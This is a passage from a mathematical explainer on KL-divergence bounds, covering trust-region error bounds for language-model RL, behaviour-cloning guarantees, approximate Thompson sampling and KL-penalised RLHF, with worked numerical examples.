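| Capped | (t − 1)α, at most 1 | n² at first, then n | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker on accumulated KL | √((t − 1)δ/2) | n^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | D | n | 8.2 | 4.1 |

All these divergences are illustrative assumptions, and the mixed bound depends heavily on the sequence divergence. A sequence divergence of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens means an average of 0.0000024 per token, a fortieth of the assumed maximum. If every token had the maximum divergence, the sequence divergence would be 0.41 and the mixed bound would be 52, worse than the n^(3/2) bound. The mixed bound grows in proportion to n only if the sequence divergence stays fixed as responses get longer.

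The adaptive bound replaces the maximum distance at each position t with the average distance D̄ₜ over the histories ρ produces:

4 Σₜ D̄ₜ × min{ 1, (n − t)α, √((n − t)δ/2) }.

Its derivation expresses the true change using the product of all n ratios and the surrogate using their sum. At token t, the surrogate omits the effect of the later ratios, so each token's weight depends on how many tokens follow it. In the worst case, the adaptive bound equals the n^(3/2) bound. If the average distance at every position were a tenth of the maximum, the adaptive bound would fall from 24.7 to about 2.5. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same asymmetry in a training rule that sets stricter limits for early tokens and counts the divergence accumulated so far in the response.

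### What a bound of 4.1 certifies

By comparison, the square-root bound limits the raw gap in expected reward between the two policies to √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the sequence divergence is 0.01. Even if every token had the maximum divergence of 0.0001, the limit would be only 0.45.

The two bounds are consistent because they limit different quantities. The 0.07 bound limits J(π) − J(ρ), the change in expected reward. The 4.1 bound limits the difference between that change and the surrogate, which is a sum over thousands of tokens and can fall outside the range −1 to 1. The raw bound is the right one for someone who only wants to know how much harm an update could do. But it gives the same limit to every policy at the same divergence, so it can't show which is better. Training needs the surrogate because an optimiser must compare many nearby policies without sampling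 new responses from each one. A small surrogate error would show that an estimated gain is real.

Li and colleagues state that π is better than ρ if L exceeds the error bound. With their numbers, that bound is 4.1, and L can never exceed it. The true change is at most D = 0.05. All expected rewards lie within an interval of width 1, so α is a valid limit on the mean advantage, half their limit of 2α. This halves the error bound to 2.05. The surrogate L is the true change minus the error, so it is at most 2.1. By the same reasoning, the mixed bound of 4nαD can certify an improvement only if α is below 1/(2n), which is about 0.00012, and the assumed value is forty times larger.

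Realistically, the surrogate L is smaller still. It equals the covariance, under ρ, between the reward and the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most ½. The deviations have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so if no ratio is far from 1, the variance of their sum is about twice the sequence divergence, or 0.02. L is then at most about ½ × √0.02 = 0.07. To guarantee any improvement, an error bound would have to be below 0.07, about sixty times smaller than 4.1. The new guarantees are therefore vacuous in this example, although the abstract calls them non-vacuous. The paper does establish how much slower than n² the error bound can grow.

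### Averages, maxima and masking

All of these error bounds contain a maximum over histories, and Li and colleagues argue that controlling an average is no substitute for controlling this maximum. Suppose ρ reaches one history with probability p, the next-token divergence there is 1 nat, and the policies agree everywhere else. The sequence divergence is then p nats, which can be as small as we like, while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

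The example proves that a small average does not imply a small maximum, but not that the surrogate error can be large when the average is small. At each history, the mean advantage is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the next-token probabilities there. Summing over tokens and averaging over histories limits the surrogate to √(n KL(ρ‖π)/2), or 4.5. Adding the limit of 0.07 on the true change gives an error bound of 4.6 that uses only the sequence divergence. This bound is lower than the 8.2 that the mixed bound gives from KL alone, but it can't certify an improvement either, because the surrogate can't exceed it.

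Trust Region Masking, the training rule that Li and colleagues propose, controls the maximum on the recorded responses:

1. While generating, store the sampling program's scores for every possible next token.
2. During training, compute the exact KL(ρ‖π) at each token from both programs' scores.
3. If any token in a response exceeds a threshold δ, give the whole response zero weight in the update.
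4. Divide by the total number of responses, including the masked ones.

Li and colleagues mask whole responses because dropping only the token where the divergence exceeds the threshold δ changes the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They acknowledge that masking a whole response doesn't bring the policies closer either. The error bound assumes that the divergence is below δ at every reachable history, in which case the rule masks nothing. The rule therefore tests this assumption as well as filtering out destructive gradients. Li and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate above 70 per cent as a diagnostic, although a single rejected response shows that the assumption, taken strictly, is false.

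They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption. The true gain is at least the masked surrogate minus the sum of the error on accepted responses, the rejection rate and D. If the rule rejects 30 per cent of responses, the masked surrogate has to exceed 0.3 plus the other two terms to guarantee an improvement.

Long responses are more likely to contain a violation. If each token independently exceeds the threshold with probability 0.0001, the rule accepts 95 per cent of 500-token responses but only 66 per cent of 4,096-token ones. This penalises long chains of reasoning, so the paper also gives variants that average a measure of mismatch over the response.

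Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME25, a set of competition problems. They used different programs for sampling and training to produce a realistic mismatch. With PPO clipping, the mismatch grew and the test score fell. Masking at a maximum of 0.05 nats per token kept training stable, and so did masking at an average of 0.001. Looser limits, a maximum of 0.1 and an average of 0.002, each failed alone but worked together. These results support masking as a filter, but they don't test the theory, because a maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the numerical example, and at 0.05 the n^(3/2) bound is about 2,600.

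### The Donsker–Varadhan formula state by state

The Donsker–Varadhan formula can also bound the raw gap one state at a time. Xie and colleagues do this in an appendix to *TeamTR*, as an aid to intuition that their main results don't require. In any state, the advantage has mean zero under ρ's action probabilities and is at most A_max in absolute value. Applying the formula and Hoeffding's lemma to the choice of action in state s gives

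E_π[A(s, a)] ≤ A_max √(2 KL(π(· | s) ‖ ρ(· | s))).

The performance difference lemma averages this mean advantage over the states π visits. If the divergence is at most δ in every state, the improvement is at most A_max √(2δ)/(1 − γ), and the same argument with −A limits the loss. The bound has no surrogate error term because the per-state limit applies to whichever states π reaches.

If we average the square roots over the histories of π instead of taking a maximum, we get the bound A_max √(2nK) for n undiscounted steps, which equals the earlier bounded-influence bound with B = 2A_max. The state-by-state argument also avoids the slack that random environments add to trajectory-level bounds, because the advantage already averages over what the environment does next.

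The state-by-state bound is much looser than the trajectory-level bound when a single reward arrives at the end. For 4,096 tokens with a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the state-by-state bound is 29, compared with 0.45 for the trajectory-level bound, because it adds up a separate possible change in expected reward for each token.

TeamTR's main theorem covers a team of language models that take turns adding to a shared text. The method updates one agent at a time, and each update changes the texts that the other agents receive. For a single update with an average KL(ρ‖π) of at most δ, the theorem's lower bound on the improvement is the surrogate minus a penalty of √(2δ) γA_max/(1 − γ)² and minus a term for errors in the estimated advantages. With exact advantages, the surrogate is at most √(2δ) A_max/(1 − γ). The penalty is at least this large when γ is ½ or more, so the theorem cannot certify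 an improvement in that range. Xie and colleagues advise treating their computed certificate as a training diagnostic, not as a literal guarantee.

The theorem is more useful for comparing ways of collecting data. If all agents learn from texts that the team produced before the first update, each later update also incurs the penalties of the earlier ones. When every update has the same limit, a round of updates to eight agents incurs 36 penalties this way, but only 8 if the team produces new texts after every update. In experiments with teams of different sizes, the measured mismatch grew as the number of agents to the power 1.94 with old texts and 1.07 with new ones. The eight-agent team answered 87.9 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark with new texts and 58.7 per cent with old ones.

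The trust region still improved results when the method included new texts. On the 2024 AIME problems, a team of three larger models scored 88.1 per cent with the full method, 71.1 per cent without new texts and 68.3 per cent without a KL limit.

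## Copying a benchmark policy from its behaviour

Demonstrating a task is often easier than writing down a reward for it. In imitation learning, the learner has recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, but no rewards, and its goal is to collect as much reward as the expert would. The expert is now the benchmark policy ρ, and π is the policy learned from the recordings. The most common method, behaviour cloning, trains π to predict the expert's next action from the history so far.

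### The divergence that cloning minimises

Most cloning programs choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is the same as minimising the log loss, the sum of −log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the steps of a run, averaged over the expert's runs. With unlimited data, this average is

E_ρ[ Σₜ −log ρ(aₜ | hₜ) ] + KL(ρ‖π).

The first term does not depend on π, so training minimises KL(ρ‖π), the reverse of K. If the return lies in a range of width R under both policies, the square-root bound with the policies exchanged gives

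J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ R√(KL(ρ‖π)/2).

As before, KL(ρ‖π) can stay small even if the learner occasionally takes an action that the expert never takes, whereas K is then infinite.

The log loss alone does not usually determine KL(ρ‖π), because it also includes the expert's entropy, which is unknown for a human demonstrator. If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action after the same history, its entropy is zero, and the average log loss on fresh expert runs estimates KL(ρ‖π).

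### The quadratic bound

For a long time, theoretical bounds on cloning were pessimistic. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed cloning in 2010 for a deterministic expert. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's runs. A run of n steps then contains a disagreement with probability at most nε, and a disagreement can lower the total reward by at most its full range R. The gap is therefore at most nεR. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, R can be as large as n, and the bound is then εn².

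In some tasks, the average loss from copying errors grows roughly with the square of the task's length. For example, a car might earn 1 for every step it stays on a narrow road and nothing from its first wrong turn onwards. If it makes a wrong turn with probability 0.001 at each step, it loses 4.9 on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200 steps. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss because a longer run has more chances to leave the road and more reward to lose afterwards.

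Suppose we have N recorded runs and M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With high probability, ε is at most about log(M)/N, so the gap is at most about nR log(M)/N. Longer runs contain more actions, but the guarantee on ε doesn't improve with n because the actions within a run depend on each other.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the factor n in this last bound is often unnecessary. Both steps of the older argument are tight, but for different policies. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, one policy might be wrong at every step in one run out of a hundred, and another might make exactly one mistake in every run. Multiplying the rate by n is accurate only for the policy that errs in every run. That policy would be easy to reject, because 1,000 recorded runs would contain 1,000 disagreements with it. The other policy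 is harder to detect, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of making any mistake in a run.

### Hellinger distance and deterministic experts

To use this observation, Foster and colleagues compare whole trajectory distributions through the Hellinger distance, whose square is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

D² is symmetric, lies between 0 and 2, and never exceeds the KL divergence in either direction. In the running example it is 1.27, compared with KL divergences of 4.44 and 3.67.

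The squared Hellinger distance suits maximum likelihood because of a short argument with the Chernoff step. Take one candidate π. Under the expert, the mean of √(P(τ | π)/P(τ | ρ)) is 1 − D²/2. The probability that π gives N recorded runs at least as high a likelihood as the expert does is therefore at most (1 − D²/2)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−ND²/2). The expert is among the candidates, so the policy that training selects has at least the expert's likelihood. Adding up the probabilities for all M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy satisfies

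D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/N.

The number of steps does not appear. The theorem for a deterministic expert, with returns between 0 and R, is

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ 4R D².

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the run, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. We can therefore measure it directly from the expert's recordings, even though they contain no histories that follow a mistake.

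A direct calculation lowers the constant from 4 to 1. For a given expert run, let w be the probability that the learner would repeat all the expert's actions. The chance of a disagreement is the average of 1 − w over expert runs, and D² is the average of 2(1 − √w), which is never smaller. The average of −log w is KL(ρ‖π), and −log w is also at least 1 − w. Hence

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ R D² ≤ R KL(ρ‖π).

For a log loss of 0.02 nats per run, this limits the gap to 2 per cent of the range, whereas the square-root bound allows 10 per cent. The square-root bound is looser because it also covers benchmarks that choose actions at random, where a policy can shift the odds among those actions with little KL divergence. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each situation, so a policy cannot differ from it in this way.

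Suppose there are M = 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs of 100 steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With δ = 0.05, log(M/δ) is 9.9. The older argument bounds the performance gap at about 99 out of a possible 100. The new theorem bounds it at 7.9, or 2.0 with the smaller constant.

Foster and colleagues attribute the improvement to the log loss. However, if the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, counting mistakes works equally well. Minimising the number of mistakes then selects a policy that matches every recorded run from start to finish. A policy that would err in a fraction q of runs matches all N recorded runs with probability at most exp(−qN), which again gives a bound without n. The improvement in this case comes from the analysis, while the log loss matters when the expert randomises.

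### Shared parameters and queries to the expert

The number of candidates, M, can reintroduce the factor n. log M need not depend on n if a policy applies the same rule at every step, but it grows in proportion to n if the policy has a separate rule for each step. The bound is then again quadratic in n when R = n. Earlier work showed that no method based only on recordings can avoid this for policies without any shared parameters. Language models and most robot controllers share parameters across steps.

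The quadratic bound had motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. DAgger's performance gap is at most about μn log(M)/N, where μ is the most that one wrong action can lower performance if the expert takes over afterwards. With shared parameters, this bound is no better than the new bound for cloning when μ is around 1 or more. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has an expected gap of at least a constant times n/N.

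Interaction can still help for other reasons. In one construction, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. A cloning learner has to learn the complicated rule, whereas an interactive learner can ignore it and learn the repair. KL divergence is a poor guide to the performance gap in such a task, since most of the disagreement between the policies doesn't affect the final reward.

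These results assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If the best candidate errs at a fraction ε′ of steps, counting mistakes leads to a gap of up to about nRε′, and the factor n is then unavoidable. The experiments in the paper satisfy the assumption by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average stayed at or below 1, longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap. In a task of closing brackets in the correct order, the gap grew with length, but so did the complexity of the expert's network, as measured by the size of its weights. This is consistent with a growing log M.

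### Experts that randomise

For a randomising expert, the theorem of Foster and colleagues has a square-root term and a linear term:

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √(6σ_ρ² D²) + C R log(R/ε) D² + ε,

where C is an unspecified constant, R is at least 1 and ε is any small positive number. The variance σ_ρ² is the sum over steps of the mean squared advantage of the expert's own actions. It counts only the variation that comes from the expert's choices. In the running example it is 9, and it stays 9 when the environment adds a fair coin flip to every round, although the variance of the return rises to 34. This is the same advantage that we gained earlier by leaving the environment's randomness untilted.

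The theorem resembles the sub-gamma bound √(2vK) + cK. For a deterministic expert, σ_ρ² is zero, so only the linear term remains, with an extra logarithm. In the running example, the square-root term alone is 8.3, less than the true gap of 10, so the linear term cannot be dropped.

With N recorded runs, the typical gap is now of order √(σ_ρ²/N) instead of 1/N, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. For example, if the benchmark flips one fair coin and repeats its choice for 100 rounds, a learner that estimates the coin's bias from 100 runs is typically wrong by about 0.05, which changes its expected return by 5. If the benchmark flips the coin again in every round, the 100 runs contain 10,000 flips, so the typical error falls to 0.005 and the change in expected return to 0.5. Both changes in return equal √(σ_ρ²/N), because σ_ρ² is 2,500 for the first benchmark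 and 25 for the second.

Copying a randomising expert can therefore take a number of demonstrations proportional to n², even when the candidates share parameters. As with the bounds for long runs, the number falls to order n if no single action can change the expert's expected return by more than a fixed amount.

### From demonstrations to a KL reference

Some training methods and safety proposals use a clone as the reference policy for later training. This requires a bound on KL divergence, which a small Hellinger distance doesn't provide. For example, if the expert takes an action once in a million runs and the clone gives that action zero probability, KL(ρ‖π) is infinite but D² is tiny.

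*Demonstration-Regularized RL* keeps the divergence finite by giving every action a positive probability. In a task with S states and A actions, the clone's probability for an action in a given state and step is found by adding one to the number of times the expert took that action there, then dividing by the expert's number of visits plus A. With high probability, KL(ρ‖π) is then at most of order SAn/N, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The factor n appears because the clone has separate probabilities for each step.

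The guarantee has large constants. With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions, n = 10 steps and N = 10,000 demonstrations, it limits the divergence to about 44 nats at 95 per cent confidence. The expected divergence is far smaller. After m visits to a state, add-one counts have an expected divergence of at most log[(m + A)/(m + 1)] from the true probabilities. Summing over states and steps gives at most S(A − 1)n/(N + 1), or 0.01 nats in this example.

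The method then collects new runs with rewards and looks for the policy that maximises J(π) minus λ times the trajectory KL from π to the clone. The expert itself is one of the policies it could choose, so the best policy π satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(ρ) − λ KL(ρ‖clone).

This explains why cloning must limit the divergence from expert to clone, although the penalty uses the divergence from the new policy to the clone. If the expert's divergence from the clone is 0.01 and λ is 10, the new policy can earn at most 0.1 less than the expert, and it may earn more. More demonstrations reduce this divergence and so allow a larger λ, which makes the second stage easier to solve. For a given accuracy, the number of new runs in the paper's guarantee therefore falls in proportion to 1/N.

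### Thompson sampling and a fast copy

A benchmark can also be a learning algorithm whose behaviour changes with its data. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a common example in bandit problems. It starts with a prior distribution over the unknown mean rewards of the arms and updates it to a posterior distribution after each reward. In every round it draws one set of means from the posterior and picks the arm with the highest drawn mean. If the posterior gives arm A a 70 per cent chance of being the best, Thompson sampling picks A with probability 0.7. It explores less and settles on one arm as the posterior concentrates.

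Thompson sampling draws from a posterior to make each decision, which can be too slow for a website that must respond within a millisecond. *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy, 2020) does this sampling offline. Between updates, the method simulates Thompson sampling's choices for many users and trains a small neural network by maximum likelihood to predict those choices. The network makes the live decisions, and the resulting rewards are used to update the posterior for the next round of training.

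A poor copy might start a feedback loop in which it collects poor data, the posterior is updated on these data, and the next copy is worse. To examine this, let f(a) be the true mean reward of arm a. Let A° be the arm that maximises f, A′ the arm that Thompson sampling would pick given the current history, and A the arm that the copy picks. Let U(a) be an upper confidence bound, calculated from the history, that probably exceeds f(a) and approaches it as data accumulate.

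Given the history, A° and A′ have the same distribution, because Thompson sampling picks each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is best. The mean of U(A°) therefore equals the mean of U(A′), and the expected regret in the round splits into three parts:

E[f(A°) − f(A)] = E[f(A°) − U(A°)] + E[U(A′) − U(A)] + E[U(A) − f(A)].

The parts that contain f also occur in the standard analysis of algorithms that pick the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. E[f(A°) − U(A°)] is positive only when the confidence bound fails, and E[U(A) − f(A)] shrinks as the copy gathers data. The remaining part is the difference between the means of one function under two action distributions. If U lies between −L and L, the square-root bound limits it to 2L√(KL/2) = L√(2KL). Averaging over histories and adding up the rounds gives

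regret of the copy ≤ usual terms + L Σₜ √(2 KLₜ),

where KLₜ is the expected divergence in round t from the choice of Thompson sampling to the choice of the copy.

KLₜ compares the copy with Thompson sampling on the copy's own data. The histories come from π while the divergence runs from ρ to π, so the sum of the KLₜ is neither K nor KL(ρ‖π). The decomposition bounds the copy's regret directly, without comparing its return with that of Thompson sampling run from the start. We therefore don't need to know how much one unlucky early reward could change the benchmark's later behaviour, which was an obstacle for the trajectory bound.

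The posterior is correct for any data, including data that a poor copy collected, so the feedback loop does not arise on average. This argument depends on averaging regret over problems drawn from the prior. Namkoong and colleagues conjecture that small errors can compound in the worst individual problems.

They also show that a sufficiently flexible copy trained on N simulated users has an error of order 1/√N per round, so its total error over n rounds is of order n/√N. For n = 100 model updates and N = 100 million user records, n/√N is 0.01.

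Namkoong and colleagues tested copies of three versions of Thompson sampling on four problems: deciding whether to eat a mushroom, choosing a warfarin dose, an artificial problem that rewards exploration, and choosing the quality of uploaded videos, using 8 million decisions logged at Facebook. The copies had about the same cumulative regret as the originals. On the warfarin problem, which has 20 possible doses, the slowest original needed 4.8 milliseconds per decision and its copy needed 0.18. For a version that picks one of several stored networks at random, copying reduced the time only from 0.23 to 0.18 milliseconds, but the copy needs less memory than the original.

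### Small constant errors and linear regret

The theorems in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) seem to contradict this reassuring conclusion. They show that when a sampler draws from an approximation to the posterior, an arbitrarily small constant error in every round can make regret grow in proportion to n. The paper measures this error with a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL.

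The sampler can fail by exploring too much. Suppose that in each round it uses the exact posterior with probability 0.99 and otherwise picks the worse of two arms. The KL divergence from the exact sampler's distribution over arms to this sampler's is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, in every round. Yet this sampler picks the worse arm with probability at least 0.01 in every round, however much data it has.

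Too little exploration can also cause linear regret. Suppose the prior gives arm 2 a 90 per cent chance of being better, and the rewards of arm 2 carry no information about the difference between the arms. A sampler that always picks arm 2 has a divergence of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, from the exact posterior choice. The posterior probability that arm 2 is better stays at 90 per cent, so the divergence stays at 0.105 nats. If arm 1 is better, the sampler loses the difference between the arms in every round. Exact Thompson sampling would try arm 1 in a tenth of the early rounds, and the rewards would show that arm 1 is better.

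The decomposition agrees with both examples. With a constant divergence ε per round, its last term, L n√(2ε), also grows in proportion to n. For the sampler that explores too much, this term bounds the loss at 0.14L per round, while the actual loss is about 0.01 times the difference between the arms. For the sampler that never tries arm 1, the divergence from the exact choice is infinite, but the square-root step also works with the reverse divergence of 0.105 and gives a bound of 0.46L. Namkoong and colleagues show that the errors add up instead of multiplying, but a sum of equal errors still grows with n, so their guarantee is useful only if the per-round divergence shrinks or is very small compared with the number of rounds.

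The two failures have different remedies. More data cannot help the sampler that explores too much. For errors measured by the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior, Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random choices restore regret that grows more slowly than n, even when the error is a large constant. The probability of a random choice must go to zero slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as 1/t does. Every arm then keeps being tried, and the posterior concentrates on the best one. As it does, a fixed divergence limits how often the sampler can pick the other arms. If the posterior gives them a total probability of one in a million, a sampler with a divergence of 0.1 can pick them at most 1.2 per cent of the time, and this share falls to zero as the posterior becomes more certain. Regret can therefore grow slowly despite a constant per-step KL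 when the benchmark itself becomes deterministic.

In a simulation with two arms of mean reward 0.6 and 0.5, Phan and colleagues gave the sampler a prior that favoured the worse arm. They either widened the posterior, with a KL error of about 2 nats, or narrowed it, with an error of about 1.5 nats. Over 100 rounds, both approximations had higher average regret than exact sampling. The wide one kept exploring, and the narrow one mostly stayed with the worse arm.

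### A language model as the sampler

When each "arm" is a whole text or a protein sequence, there are too many arms to compare, even offline. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, train a language model to generate candidates with approximately the probability that each is the best. Their method, ToSFiT, uses a separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, to predict the reward μ(x) of a candidate x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. Fine-tuning then raises the objective

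V(π) = E_π[ μ(x) + σ(x)√(−2 ln π(x)) ].

The second part rewards the model for proposing uncertain candidates, and more so if it rarely proposes them.

The regret bound again has a usual term and an error term. The maximum of V is at least the expected reward of the best candidate, so the expected regret in one round is at most the amount by which π falls short of that maximum plus the average exploration bonus. Summing the bonuses with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

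expected regret ≤ √(C H γ n) + Σₜ E[shortfall of πₜ].

Here C depends only on the noise, H is the policy's average entropy (how spread out its choices are), and γ is the most information that n observations could give about the rewards. The shortfall is a Bregman divergence, a different way to compare two distributions. It is in units of reward, so it appears in the bound without a square root. As with KL, a constant error in each round gives linear regret. The theorem assumes the rewards come from the Gaussian process, while the experiments use fixed rewards and enlarge the model's uncertainty to compensate.

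Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on writing answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits, with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 25 repetitions. ToSFiT found better candidates in fewer trials than seven alternatives, including an evolutionary search and a language model that performs Thompson sampling through its prompt. When they removed the number of qubits from the prompt for the circuit task, the results became much worse. A high learning rate helped at first, but the model then lost useful knowledge from its original training and stopped improving. The experiments support the method but don't test the theorem's bound, because they measure the best reward found so far and the theorem limits cumulative regret.

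### One policy in two environments

Bandit theory also uses KL divergence to prove lower bounds on the regret of every policy. These proofs compare the same policy in two environments that differ in the reward distributions of some arms. The divergence between the two distributions of histories is the sum, over those arms, of the expected number of times the policy picks the arm multiplied by the divergence between the arm's two reward distributions.

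Suppose a familiar arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. An unfamiliar arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so each wrong pick lowers the expected reward by 0.1. Each pick of the unfamiliar arm adds 0.081 nats to the KL divergence between the histories in the two environments. If a policy picks it 10 times on average in the environment where it is bad, the divergence is 0.81 nats. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.745.

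Picking the unfamiliar arm in more than half of the n rounds is a mistake in one environment, and failing to do so is a mistake in the other. The probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least 1 − 0.745 = 0.255, and each mistake adds at least 0.05n to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regrets in the two environments therefore add up to at least 127, so at least one of them is 63.5 or more. To prevent this sum from growing in proportion to n, the policy has to pick the unfamiliar arm more often as n grows. If its regret is to grow only logarithmically in both environments, the number of times it picks that arm must grow at least in proportion to log n.

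A small KL divergence between two policies in one environment guarantees that their returns are similar, but here the divergence is between two environments under one policy. If it is small, the policy cannot distinguish the environments and must do badly in at least one of them. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins obtained the exact long-run growth rate of regret in 1985. Russo and Van Roy (2014) note in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* that this rate depends on a ratio of differences in mean reward to KL divergences.

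### Before and after learning which arm is best

Russo and Van Roy compare two predictions of an arm's reward. One uses the current posterior, and the other also assumes that a particular arm is best. The KL divergence between these predictions, averaged over the arms Thompson sampling may pick and the arms that may be best, equals the expected information the next reward provides about which arm is best.

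They define the information ratio as the square of the expected regret in a round divided by this expected information. If the ratio is never above Γ, Thompson sampling can have high regret in a round only if it learns a lot in that round. The total information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the best arm, which is the entropy H(A°) of the prior probabilities that each arm is best. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

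expected regret ≤ √(Γ H(A°) n).

The square-root bound can be used to limit Γ. For rewards in a range of width 1, learning that arm a is the best raises its predicted mean by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the predictions after and before learning this. Thompson sampling picks a with the probability that it is best, so its expected regret in each round is the average of these increases. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again shows that Γ is at most half the number of arms. With two arms that are equally likely to be best and 100 rounds, the regret is at most √(0.693 × 100) = 8.3. If the prior gives one arm a 99 per cent probability of being better, the limit falls to 2.4.

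When the mean rewards depend linearly on d known features of the arms, Γ is at most d/2, regardless of the number of arms. Trying one arm then provides information about the others, and Thompson sampling uses this information without any change to the algorithm.

Vashishtha and Maillard (2025), in *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits*, derive the central inequality from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For a sub-Gaussian reward with variance proxy σ², learning that an arm is best raises its predicted mean reward by at most σ√(2KL), and the regret over n rounds with k arms is at most σ√(2kn log k). The same mathematical step gives the bound between policies, but here P and Q are two predictions of one arm's reward. A large divergence between them means the algorithm learns quickly.

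Their algorithm places a prior on each arm's entire reward distribution, so it doesn't have to assume a shape such as a bell curve. They used a crop simulator to test it on choosing among seven planting dates for maize. The distribution of simulated yields has several peaks, including one at zero for failed harvests. The algorithm had much lower regret than a standard confidence-bound algorithm and a simpler version of Thompson sampling adapted to general rewards.

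## Language models tuned under a KL penalty

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then tune it towards responses that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they would choose. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

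These scores are a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The training objective therefore also penalises movement away from the model that entered this stage. That model is the benchmark ρ, which the literature on language models calls the reference policy. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, training tries to maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − βK,

where β is the penalty weight and K is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, averaged over prompts.

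Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives only the highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, maximising reward alone made the models' text less fluent and less varied.

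### The tilted reference policy

The penalised objective is β times E_π[r/β] − K, which is the expression that the Gibbs variational principle maximises. For each prompt, the best policy is therefore the reference policy tilted by exp(r/β):

π_β(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ρ[exp(r(x, y)/β)].

The largest value of the objective is β log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The difficulty with random environments does not arise here because, once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens.

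The slack identity from the tilting proof gives the amount by which any other policy falls short:

(objective at π_β) − (objective at π) = β KL(π‖π_β).

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and β is 0.5. A correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², so π_β is correct with probability 0.649. Its K is 0.474 nats and its objective is 0.4116. A policy that is correct with probability 0.9 earns more reward, but its K is 1.146 nats and its objective is 0.3271. The shortfall of 0.0845 equals β times this policy's KL divergence from π_β, which is 0.169 nats.

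Korbak and colleagues interpret π_β as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this view, tuning can fail because the reward may define the wrong target or because training may not reach the target. A small KL(π‖π_β) rules out only the second failure.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π_β shows that r − β log(π_β/ρ) equals β log Z(x) for every response to a given prompt. In the example, it is 0.4116 for both the correct and the wrong answer. Cao and colleagues use this fact to explain why some methods can train on responses from a different policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If the rewards include the KL penalty, every response's reward equals the average at the optimum, so no response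 pushes the policy away from the optimum, whichever policy generated it.

The same algebra works for several reference policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that if the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from each reference policy, the best policy is a tilt of their weighted geometric mean. A response with zero probability under any one of the reference policies therefore has zero probability under the tuned policy.

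### How much data the optimum requires

The shortfall caused by an inaccurate reward is at most quadratic in the error. Suppose an estimated reward differs from the actual reward by at most η for every response. The policy that is optimal for the estimate is π_β tilted again, by the error divided by β. The variance bound used to prove Hoeffding's lemma limits this policy's divergence from π_β to at most η²/(2β²), so by the shortfall identity its shortfall is at most η²/(2β). For η = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0125.

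Estimation errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so reducing it to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. Without the penalty, the number is proportional to 1/ε².

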